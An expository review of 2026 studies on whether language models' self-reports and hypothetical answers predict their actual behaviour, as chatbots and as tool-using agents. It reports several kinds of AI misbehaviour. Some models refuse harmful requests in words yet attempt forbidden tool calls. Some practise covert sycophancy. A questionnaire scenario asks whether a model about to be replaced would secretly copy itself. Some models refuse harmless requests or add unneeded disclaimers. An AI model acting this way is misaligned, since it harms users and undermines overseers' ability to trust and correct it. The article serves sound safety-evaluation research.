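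*Hypothetically Nudging* (Gandhi, Kiyawat and colleagues, 2023), a poster on an earlier version of the work, lists the real behaviours: stopping for a doughnut, choosing the healthier of two cookies, picking a delayed investment, turning down the heating and signing up to share car journeys. Across the four versions, the scenario was either a single screen or a longer sequence with images and personal details, and it either named the real brands and places or used general terms.

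The hypothetical answers nearly always predicted the direction of a nudge's effect correctly, but their estimates of its size varied widely. The researchers call these estimates unreliable for practical calculations such as weighing a policy's costs and benefits. According to the abstract of the earlier version, *Prospects for using hypothetical nudges to approximate real behavior change*, none of the four designs reliably reduced the error. Adding detail did not consistently help, although fuller descriptions had brought answers closer to behaviour in the moral decisions.

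People also overstated what they would do, especially when there was no nudge. This can hide a nudge's effect. If 70% say they would choose the healthier cookie without a nudge, a nudge can raise that figure by at most 30 points. The survey then can't show a doubling, even if the nudge would double the share who really choose it from 20% to 40%.

The answers seemed most accurate when the real effect was extremely small, but in such cases assuming that the nudge does nothing would also be nearly right, without a survey. The 20 experiments are also weaker evidence that the answers predict the direction of an effect than their number implies, because each field study supplied the real result for four of them. Assuming that nudges generally work as intended might also have got most of the directions right.

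The study compared the survey estimates directly with the field results, so it isn't evidence against calibration. Five nudges in five different areas of life would also be too few to fit a reliable rule. A company with records of 100 similar past nudges could collect hypothetical answers about each, fit a rule to 80 and test it on the other 20.

### When a calibrated rule stops working

A rule may fail with new people because they may overstate by a different amount. For example, the line for case B would give poor forecasts for investors who do exactly as they say. Bernheim and colleagues advise against using their method when each case is a different individual, since there is little reason to expect everyone's answers to relate to their actions in the same way. In 2013 they also cited List and Shogren's finding that corrections based on individuals' characteristics did not transfer reliably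 from one setting to another. If a researcher can't survey the people who will act, one remedy is to keep only the respondents whose answers about past cases came close to what people did.

When the stakes change, people may give answers outside the range of the data used to fit the rule. For an investor who says 90%, the line in case B forecasts 42%, but none of the six investors said more than 60%. Even an answer within the range may mean something different if the windfall is $100,000 instead of $1,000. Bernheim and colleagues expect people to predict their responses to modest price changes better than to extreme ones, because people may find uses for a much cheaper product that they didn't think of when answering.

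A question that helps to forecast some choices may be irrelevant to new kinds of choice. How tasty something is helps to forecast sales of crisps and ice cream, but not of novels. Whether friends would approve of a purchase is relevant to many more products. Some choices are also hard to put into a question, such as buying a car, which involves test drives and talking to friends, or switching from driving to public transport, which may change other habits too.

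Financial advisers use general questionnaires about risk to judge how a client will behave in a crash. In *When it comes to the crunch*, Brooks and Williams (2022) presented British investors with realistic loss scenarios in a large survey. Conventional measures of risk tolerance did not adequately distinguish those who would sell from those who would hold on. Past experience, emotions and personality, including confidence in managing money, were significant predictors. The investors sold only in the scenarios, so the survey doesn't show what would predict real sales, but it gives advisers little reason to trust a general questionnaire to predict how clients will behave in a crash.

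Researchers can test for some of these failures by holding out cases that differ from the rest as much as the cases they want to forecast will. A price cut makes every snack more attractive, so when Bernheim and colleagues were choosing between rules for forecasting snack choices, they fitted the rules to the less popular half of the snacks and tested them on the more popular half, then did the reverse. For policies, they suggest holding out a whole class at a time. A researcher forecasting a language model's behaviour could similarly hold out a whole kind of situation.

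Even this can't show how much a motive matters if that motive hardly varied in the observed cases. Social approval may have little to do with which snacks people buy, so an automatic procedure for choosing predictors could discard it. The rule would then fail for charitable donations, where approval may matter a great deal.

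## Setting up the same comparison for a language model

To run the three checks on a language model, a researcher has to decide who answers, what differs from one data point to the next, and which act to compare the answers with. Surveys of people involve the same decisions, but some of the usual solutions don't work for models, and a few others work only for models.

### Who is the respondent?

An investor who fills in a questionnaire is the same person who later sells the shares, but a language model's name can cover several different respondents. The simplest is the model given only the question. Most products add a *system prompt*, text that a company places before every conversation to set the model's role and rules. An *agent* is a model connected to a program, called a *scaffold*, that gives it information, runs the commands it writes and returns the results so it can take the next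 step.

The system prompt alone can change behaviour a lot. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five openly available models harmful requests, both in an ordinary chat and with tools, such as one for sending wire transfers. For the requests that a model refused in chat, they counted how often it made an unsafe tool call when it had the tools. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rate was 37% under a neutral system prompt and 11% under one with safety reminders. For Mistral-7B, a prompt that encouraged tool use raised the rate from 25% to 49%. A researcher who asks the hypothetical question under one prompt and tests the behaviour under another may therefore measure only the difference between the prompts.

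The name doesn't even guarantee which model replies. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, discarded 2,000 records from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Pro because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced the answers.

Keeping the answer from influencing the behaviour is easier with a model than with a person, because a model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next unless a program stores it. A researcher can ask the question in one conversation and test the behaviour in another. The conversations have to be separate because, as Gu, Wang and Han (2025) warn in *Alignment Revisited*, a model that can see its earlier answer often tries to stay consistent with it. A researcher can also stop an agent halfway through a task, copy everything it has seen so far, ask one copy what it would do next and let the other continue.

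### Many models or many situations?

To find out whether models that say they would resist pressure from users really do, a researcher could copy the investor surveys by asking each model what it would do, testing it, and correlating the answers with the behaviour. But each model supplies only one data point, and studies seldom include more than a few dozen models. With 20 unrelated models, an observed correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.16 to 0.66. With the 1,345 brokerage clients in Dorn and Huberman's survey, the same correlation would have an interval from about 0.25 to 0.35.

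Models from the same developer are also related, because developers reuse data and methods from one model to the next. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 18 models on everyday tasks and found similar habits within model families. For example, GPT and Gemma models often finished a task without running any code, while Claude and Qwen models often ran code both before and after producing a first result. Six models from one company therefore add less information than six unrelated models would, just as six members of one family add less to a survey than six strangers.

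A correlation based on only a few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on two safety tests. In one, a model reads records of what AI agents did and has to recognise the harmless ones. In the other, it acts as an agent and should not carry out harmful tasks. Among seven models, those that did better on one test tended to do worse on the other, with a *rank correlation* (the correlation between two orderings) of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or above, or −0.5 or below. Even with the full set, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer's models were left out.

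In the other design, the researcher keeps the model fixed and varies the situation. Each kind of situation is a *condition*, such as one mild objection or a series of angry ones. The researcher asks the model how often it would give way in each condition, then measures how often it does. The studies of disgusting foods and snacks used this design, with each food as a data point.

This design answers a different question. The table below uses invented numbers. The first number in each cell is the percentage of conversations in which a model says it would give way, and the second is the percentage in which it does.

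| Model | One objection | Repeated objections | Angry objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 40 | 20 / 50 | 30 / 60 |
| B | 20 / 30 | 30 / 40 | 40 / 50 |
| C | 30 / 20 | 40 / 30 | 50 / 40 |

Each model correctly predicts which kinds of pressure affect it most, so the correlation within each model is 1. But the model with the lowest answers gives way most often, so the correlation between the three models' averages is −1. Pooling all nine points gives a correlation of 0, which describes neither relation. A company that used these answers to choose a model would pick A, the worst of the three, but a developer who had already built A could use its answers to find where it most needed work.

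Running more conversations makes each measured rate more precise. A rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points after 100 conversations and about 1 point after 10,000. But ten conditions still give only ten data points for the correlation, and the conditions may be as closely related as models are, for instance if five of them differ only in how angry the user is. The result also applies only to the model tested. Testing five models on the same conditions gives five separate correlations, which may not agree.

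### A ladder of real acts

For people, the consequences of a real act were things like money, a spoonful of pigs' feet or a neighbour's citizenship. Whether anything matters to a model is disputed, but the comparison doesn't depend on it. What matters is whether the model's output has the effect in question, so that an email goes out or a user is left with a wrong answer. By this standard, the acts that researchers use form a ladder, from least to most real:

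1. *A forced choice in a described scene.* The model reads that it is driving a car towards five pedestrians and answers A or B. Nothing follows from the answer.
2. *A task that the model must then perform.* The model chooses between two pieces of work and has to do the one it chose.
3. *Tool use in a simulated workplace.* The model can send emails, change files or move money in a setting that researchers have built. The consequences exist only inside the simulation.
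4. *Ordinary deployment.* People use the model for their own purposes, and what it does affects them or others.

The test in which a user keeps objecting to a correct answer belongs on the second rung. An act doesn't have to be a choice between options. For example, *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted in a task that led to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

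Collecting data takes longer on each higher rung. A researcher can try thousands of situations in an afternoon on the first rung, but on the fourth, like an economist with brokerage records, they can't choose the situations and may wait a long time for a rare one.

### Comparing one hypothetical with another

Many studies that report a gap between models' stated and revealed preferences only compare a model's general answers with its choices in described scenarios. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it said yes. They then told it that it was controlling a car about to hit five pedestrians. It chose to swerve if that meant hitting one other person, but not if it meant hitting two. The researchers called the general answer a stated preference and the choices about the car revealed preferences, and counted the refusal to hit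 two people as a deviation.

They used 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and several scenes for each question. Their simplest measure was

deviation = |share of scenes in which the model follows the principle − share of wordings in which it endorses it|

This averaged 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives extra weight to departures from a nearly unanimous answer. It was 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. Gu and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply. But they calculated both measures from the same answers, and those answers can't show what happened inside the model.

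The results show that small details of a scene can change a model's answer, but there was no real car. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the "revealed" choices were hypothetical too, and that the models had no good reason to think they were facing a real one. The deviation is therefore an inconsistency between two hypothetical answers and can't show hypothetical bias.

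Some of the pairs were not inconsistent. The general question in one pair was whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner. In the matching scenario, the model had to play Kate, who is attractive and earns $80,000, and choose between two men. A model could answer that most people put looks first and still, without contradiction, have Kate choose the richer man.

Agreement on the first rung proves just as little. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a ranking of outcomes to each model's choices. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of further choices of the same kind, compared with 50% for guessing. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues report that Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable effect when they tried to use these preferences to get better work out of the models. The models' answers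 had predicted only their other answers, as in Thurstone's experiment with hats and shoes.

Estimates can also change when a model interacts with another player. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models seemed to give more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in one-off questions than in strategic games.

### When the model may decline to choose

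Gu and colleagues excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet from their analysis because it gave neutral replies to about 84% of the general questions, despite instructions to pick a side. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the treatment of such replies affects the result.

They asked 24 models which of two values, such as privacy and truthfulness, should take priority when they conflict, covering every pair among 16 values. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas from a collection that Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* In one, the model is an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. Each dilemma offers two actions, and choosing one counts as a win for the values behind it and a loss for the values behind the other. The researchers ranked the 16 values for each model twice, once from its stated priorities and once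 from its choices in the dilemmas, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

When the models had to choose every time, the correlation varied widely across models. Letting them answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, but not in the dilemmas, raised it markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B. Allowing neutral answers in both brought it down to around zero or below for many models.

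Both changes happened because the researchers discarded the neutral answers before ranking the values. A model with no settled preference between privacy and creativity may pick one because of the wording, and dropping such picks removes noise from the stated ranking. Survey researchers do something similar when they use certainty follow-ups to count only confident buyers. In the dilemmas, though, many models stayed neutral so often that too few choices remained for a stable ranking.

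The figure of 0.7 therefore describes only the views that the model committed to. Even the most decisive of the 24 models declined to choose between the abstract values 48% of the time, and some models always declined. The correlation alone doesn't show whether a model has consistent priorities or has expressed very few.

Among the 16 models with a published capability score, agreement tended to be closer in the more capable models when neutral answers were allowed only on the stated side (rank correlation 0.58). The correlations in the other two versions were −0.20 and −0.04. This is weak evidence that agreement improves with capability, because the sample is small, the models are related, and only one of the three versions showed the pattern.

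Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its system prompt and told it to follow that ranking in the dilemmas. Agreement often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models. If a model can't follow its own ranking when told to, the ranking is probably a poor summary of how it chooses.

Forcing a choice is easier to justify in the dilemmas than in the abstract questions. A model actually monitoring a clinical trial either reports an error or doesn't, although it may be able to ask a person first. But the dilemmas only describe such a trial, so this study also compares one set of hypothetical answers with another.

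### Twenty models that had to do the work

*AI Revealed Preferences* moves up to the second rung. Twenty models from ten companies, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between two pieces of work. They named their choice on the first line of the reply and then had to start on it. There were three experiments:

- *Length.* The models chose between a task and a version twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. For the same amount of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version when the work was tedious. This difference was larger in more capable models.
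- *Questions.* The models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. The other 20 were "leisure" questions, designed to prompt the kind of text that models produce when they can write whatever they like, which is mostly contemplative essays. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best. All 20 tended to avoid ethical judgements and requests for recommendations.
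- *Jobs.* The models chose between professional tasks from nine sectors. They favoured professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate.

The researchers also estimated how particular features of a question affected its chances, using the Elo scale from chess. If a feature lowers a question's rating by d points, its chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar question is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

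Questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome lost about 310 points, which gives them about a 14% chance of being chosen. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids an awkward truth by answering a different question.

A model that chooses to sort 160 words then has to sort them, so its choice has a consequence. It is unclear whether the task is a burden for a program that doesn't get tired, and the researchers acknowledge that output length is only a stand-in for effort. In the jobs experiment, they cut the models off after 300 tokens (roughly 200 words) to save money. The models didn't know this when they chose, so it shouldn't have affected their choices.

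The labels are a bigger problem because the leisure questions were machine-written, while the questions they competed with came from Quora users. Models also preferred well-written questions, so writing quality may explain some of their apparent preference for leisure. Some models also strongly favoured the option in one position, first or second. The researchers corrected the ratings for this, but excluding these models weakened the evidence that more capable models choose more consistently.

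The study's main limitation for testing whether answers predict acts is that it has no hypothetical answers to compare with the acts. These would be easy to add. A researcher could show each model the same pairs in separate conversations and ask only which it would choose, with no work to follow. With 900 pairs of questions for each model, this would allow all three checks on each model. The researchers expect that models recognising the test would matter less here than in most evaluations, because few of the choices have an obvious right answer.

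### Can a questionnaire stand in for an agent?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's replies to short descriptions are a poor guide to how agents built on that model will behave. They identify two assumptions behind such tests:

- *Scaffold-generalisation.* The model's answers carry over to what it does in real situations when it runs inside a scaffold.
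- *Situation-generalisation.* Its behaviour can be generalised with enough confidence across the real situations that matter.

They mainly dispute the first assumption. In their example, a model reads in a questionnaire that a new version will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same company would see lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about the new version. It would have to work out that the email was about its own replacement and that it could copy itself. It would act through a series of commands instead of picking yes or no, and would see the result of each. The scaffold might also give it a memory and prompt it to make plans. Any of these differences could change what it does.

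The evidence Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite varies in strength. The most relevant studies found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents. Other studies measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. In one, a scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to 74%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question open. They also accept that well-designed questionnaires may be valid for models that people use only in chat.

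The best reply is to test the first assumption, as Gringras did. Six models answered the same safety questions without a scaffold and inside three different scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools in a loop, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. These two scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and both passed an equivalence test with a tolerance of 2 points, set in advance. The third scaffold, which split each question into parts for separate copies to answer, lowered the share by 7.3 points. It usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. Even without that scaffold, switching between multiple-choice and open answers changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on some tests, though different scoring methods may explain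 part of this change.

This is good evidence that a scaffold doesn't automatically change a model's answers. But these agents were answering test questions, with no access to anything outside the test. In the first scaffold, only about a quarter of the runs used a tool, and the rest were effectively single replies. The averages also hide large differences between models. With the question-splitting scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted a user's opinion 16.8 points less often, while Llama 4 resisted 18.8 points more often.

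Giving models tools they could use to do harm produces larger gaps. The table shows results for the 384 harmful requests that Gupta and colleagues gave each model. The last column is calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
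| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Refusing a request in chat did not guarantee that a model would avoid unsafe calls, but it was partly predictive. All five models made unsafe calls less often on requests they had refused in chat than on the others. Llama's rate was half as high on the refused requests, while Qwen's was only slightly lower. Command R's figures are low partly because it used tools for only 11% of the harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe.

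The two versions of each request also differed in wording, because the version with tools named the tools to use. Refusing in chat is itself behaviour, so this study compares two kinds of behaviour and doesn't test whether models can predict their own behaviour.

A language model's words can contradict its actions even within a single interaction. In Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 266 requests in words under a system prompt that encouraged tool use, but attempted the forbidden tool call in 211 of those cases.

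Text tests do better at ranking models. Wang, Han and colleagues compared a text test, in which prompts try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, with the test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks. Across 19 models, the rank correlation was 0.72 after allowing for general knowledge, though grouping the models by developer gives a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. The argument against questionnaires is therefore strongest when someone uses them to estimate how often a model will act safely, for example by assuming that a model which gives safe answers 99% of the time will act safely 99% of the time as an agent, and weaker when someone uses them to decide which of several models to examine first.

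Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend their argument to safety training, which also relies mostly on short exchanges of text. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) offers a partial reply. It trained several models on written refusals and then tested their tool calls. In some cases the models made fewer harmful calls and kept making legitimate ones, but in others they stopped making legitimate calls as well.

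Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest validating safety tests on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have a known dangerous tendency. If a questionnaire gives the same results for these models as for ordinary ones, it is not measuring that tendency. A questionnaire that gives different results passes this first check, but it might still miss a model that hides the tendency.

The second assumption is a problem for tests of agents too. Nobody can yet assume that an agent will behave much the same in other settings, as we assume of a car when we judge it safe after a few test drives. An agent that behaves well in a simulated bank may not behave well in a simulated hospital or a real bank. Researchers could fit a forecasting rule without data from one simulated workplace, then test it there. This would show whether the rule works in a new simulated workplace, but not whether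 it works in a real one.

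## What the three checks have found in language models

In studies published in 2026, correlations between what language models say and what they do range from clearly negative to above 0.9. Most of the correlations near zero come from general questions about a model's character, and most of the high ones come from questions that closely resemble the behaviour being measured.

### Correlations across models

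Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether asking models how cautious or long-winded they are would help someone choose between them. Earlier studies used personality questionnaires written for people, so their poor results might only have meant that human traits don't suit models. Contreras instead wrote 300 questions about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for, and asked 25 models from 17 developers each question 30 times.

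A statistical analysis grouped 100 of the questions into five traits:

- *Responsiveness*, or adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- *Deference*, or keeping to what the user asked and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness*, or being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness*, or giving original and opinionated answers.
- *Verbosity*, or adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of more help.

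Each model's scores hardly changed from one run to the next. To see whether the scores matched behaviour, Contreras had every model reply five times to each of 20 ordinary user requests. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies for the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The table shows how the resulting scores correlate across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Automated and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
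|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 | |

A correlation near zero is uninformative if the human ratings are too noisy for anything to correlate with them. The last column therefore gives the *noise ceiling*, the highest correlation that a perfect self-report could reach. Contreras estimated the ratings' reliability by repeatedly splitting each model's human ratings into two random halves and correlating the halves. The ceiling is the square root of that reliability, and it ranges from about 0.55 for deference and verbosity to 0.78 for guardedness. Self-reports had an average correlation of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18), far below the ceiling. The automated raters averaged 0.51 against the same human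 ratings, so the ratings were not too noisy to predict.

The result is clearest for guardedness, because people agreed most about which models were cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded.

With only 25 models, the results for single traits are uncertain. The interval for boldness's correlation runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so a moderate relation is still possible. Verbosity is the only trait for which self-reports may be useful. Its correlation is about 0.7 after correcting for noise, but the uncorrected interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer replies (the correlation with word count was 0.12), although people's ratings of verbosity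 reflected length.

Contreras also found that self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with automated ratings from language models but only 0.18 with human ratings. Researchers who used only automated ratings would have concluded that models describe this trait fairly well. The difference between the two correlations is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04) and was one of several comparisons, so the finding needs to be replicated.

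The questionnaire also included scenarios in which the model picked one of four responses. These answers ranked the models in an order unrelated to their ranking on the general statements about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07). A model's general description of itself therefore poorly predicts even its other answers. The comparison with behaviour used only the general statements, so it doesn't show whether the scenario answers would have predicted behaviour better.

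In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) matched the questions to the behaviour more closely. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 155 statements about what the model recommends, such as trying to see someone's side when upset with them. The statements covered empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. Twenty-five models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, then advised users in 2,262 scenarios built from the same statements.

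In one scenario, the user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. The models had to recommend either booking or waiting. Three people checked that each scenario was a fair test of its statement, and ten others said which of its two actions they preferred. For the Iceland trip, all ten preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

The comparison with self-reports left out scenarios like this one, where people largely agreed. A model that generally recommends seeing the other person's side can reasonably make an exception when the other person is clearly in the wrong. In the remaining scenarios, no more than 70% of people preferred the same action.

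All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This gap may not be hypothetical bias, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular percentage of impulsive advice, and the researchers had kept only dilemmas on which people were divided. Comparing how the models rank against each other is a fairer test, but the self-reports often did not predict which models gave more impulsive or more empathetic advice.

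Taubenfeld and colleagues also tested whether each model, taken separately, acted more often on the statements it endorsed more strongly. For several traits, the relation was negative. They advise reading this as the lack of a dependable relation rather than a stable reversal, so a forecaster shouldn't just reverse the ratings. The results describe what models advise when a user insists on a clear answer. Without that instruction, most models often hedged, as many did when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers.

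### Specific questions and separate conversations

Psychologists found long ago that broad personality traits poorly predict what people do in a particular situation, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.2. Stated intentions to do a specific thing are better predictors, with a correlation of about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same is true of 11 language models. The models answered one questionnaire on the *Big Five*, a standard set of broad traits such as agreeableness, and another on a specific behaviour, for example whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a certain card game.

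The researchers measured four behaviours: risk-taking in the card game, honesty in reporting confidence, sycophancy in a test modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, and stereotyped associations. They tested each model under 54 combinations of settings, prompts and questionnaire versions, and correlated its answers with its behaviour. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in half the experiment and in separate conversations in the other half. The table gives the average correlations for the specific questions.

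| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For the first three behaviours, the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 or 0.07 in the same conversation, which is indistinguishable from zero. Specific questions therefore made a large difference, but for sycophancy the benefit disappeared when the task came in a new conversation.

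The self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups (0.59), but on average a model's sycophancy with the questionnaire in view was unrelated to its sycophancy without it. For Qwen 235B, the relation was almost perfectly reversed (−0.96). The questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, much as asking people about charity can prompt them to give. Behaviour on the association test barely changed between set-ups (0.98), so the questionnaire can't have had much influence on it.

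But the stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this negative relation, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A forecaster could use such a relation if it were reliable, but anyone who believed the stated intention would be misled.

When the researchers pooled the behaviours, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66), still had a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation dropped from 0.72 within one conversation to −0.14 in separate ones, so a test within one conversation would have made it look like one of the most self-aware models in the sample. Someone who relies on a model's answers will usually meet the behaviour in a different conversation, so the second column matters more in practice.

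Many companies use the system prompt to give their chatbot a character, and Kocielnik and colleagues tested 30 such characters. The characters made self-reports more varied and usually more stable between conversations, but did not make behaviour match the self-reports. The correlation between the two across conversations rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell to 0.38 for honesty. If a company tells a chatbot to be a cautious adviser, the chatbot's description of itself as cautious is weak evidence that it will give cautious advice.

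### From preferences to advice and effort

Researchers can also ask a model what it prefers and test whether it acts accordingly. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) is a study by Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They asked five unnamed frontier models to choose between every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients, and used the choices to rank the recipients for each model. As a check, they also had each model rank 36 of the recipients directly. Each model's two rankings had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92.

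In separate conversations, a user then asked which of two recipients to give money to. The ranking from this advice correlated almost perfectly with the ranking from the model's preferences (0.94 to 0.98). When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. All five models also refused more often to give advice about recipients lower in their preference ranking (0.57 to 0.83). Slama and colleagues measured refusal by counting how many times they had to repeat a question before getting an answer.

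These are the strongest results in favour of stated preferences. They matter to users, who may not know that a model's preferences affect its advice or its willingness to help. But "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. The advice matched the stated preferences about as well as the answers to two differently worded preference questions matched each other. The request for advice also described the choice as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

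The next test measured behaviour less closely related to the question. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages for a user in a competition where each correct answer would earn a donation for a named recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, and two showed no clear relation. Another tended to be less accurate when it preferred the recipient, but this was statistically significant on only one of two sets of questions.

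One of the positive results has a strong correlation, 0.64, but that model's accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the recipients it liked least to 89.5% for those it liked most. Each recipient's score came from more than 9,000 questions, which removed most of the noise, so the model's preferences could predict the ranking of the scores fairly well even though the scores barely differed. On longer tasks that required web searches or hacking skills, preferences had no significant effect, but the researchers tested only ten recipients and would have missed a small effect.

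*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes a similar test of effort. The seven models' rankings of outcomes had already predicted their further choices well. Zhou and Ackerman then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. That outcome was among the model's highest-ranked in one version of the prompt and among its lowest-ranked in the other.

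Three language models judged which of the two pieces was better without seeing what the prompt had promised. Zhou and Ackerman also varied the prompts in other ways to make sure that a difference in effort could show up in the tasks and that the judges could detect it. The table shows how often the first version in each pair won, excluding ties.

| Comparison | First version wins |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, compared with one the model disliked | 51.2% |
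| Strong appeal to do well, compared with none | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class", compared with "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, compared with no cause | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so if preferences improved the work at all, the effect was small. In the second row, the models wrote better when asked to, and the judges noticed. In the last row, the models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The outcome promised in the prompt could therefore affect the writing, but the models' own rankings made no measurable difference.

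One objection is that a model may not believe that its essay will save anyone's life. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum discussion of the experiment, a reply to a reader concedes that it is hard to make such a task realistic without hinting at what the researchers want. *Value Leakage* reported that the recipient of a donation did affect how long models persisted, so the lack of an effect on writing quality may not extend to every kind of effort.

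Neither of these studies asked the models to predict their own behaviour. A model's preference for one charity over another is not a prediction that it will work harder for that charity. A conscientious translator might care much more about one client's cause than another's and still do equally good work for both. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may have this effect, by making them do their best whoever benefits. If so, preferences might still matter when it is unclear what being helpful requires. They also suggest another explanation, that the preferences are shallow associations from the training text, which produce consistent rankings but have little influence on anything else.

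### Forecasting play in games

The closest thing to a full predictive check is *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, from October 2026. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts gave three recent open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) 15 sets of one-off choices, such as how to divide tokens between themselves and someone else. They used the answers to estimate how much each model values four things, according to the formula

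value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × partner's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

Here m, q and e are the weights on money, equality and the environment, and a is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner. When not told what to value, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own, so a was about 0.5.

The same models then played three games against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In the *public goods game*, a player keeps or contributes each token. Suppose a contributed token returns 0.6 to the player, a net loss of 0.4, and gives 0.8 to the partner. If *a* is 0.5 and we ignore equality and the environment, each contribution is worth 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the player should contribute everything. If *a* is 0, each contribution is worth −0.4, so the player should keep everything.

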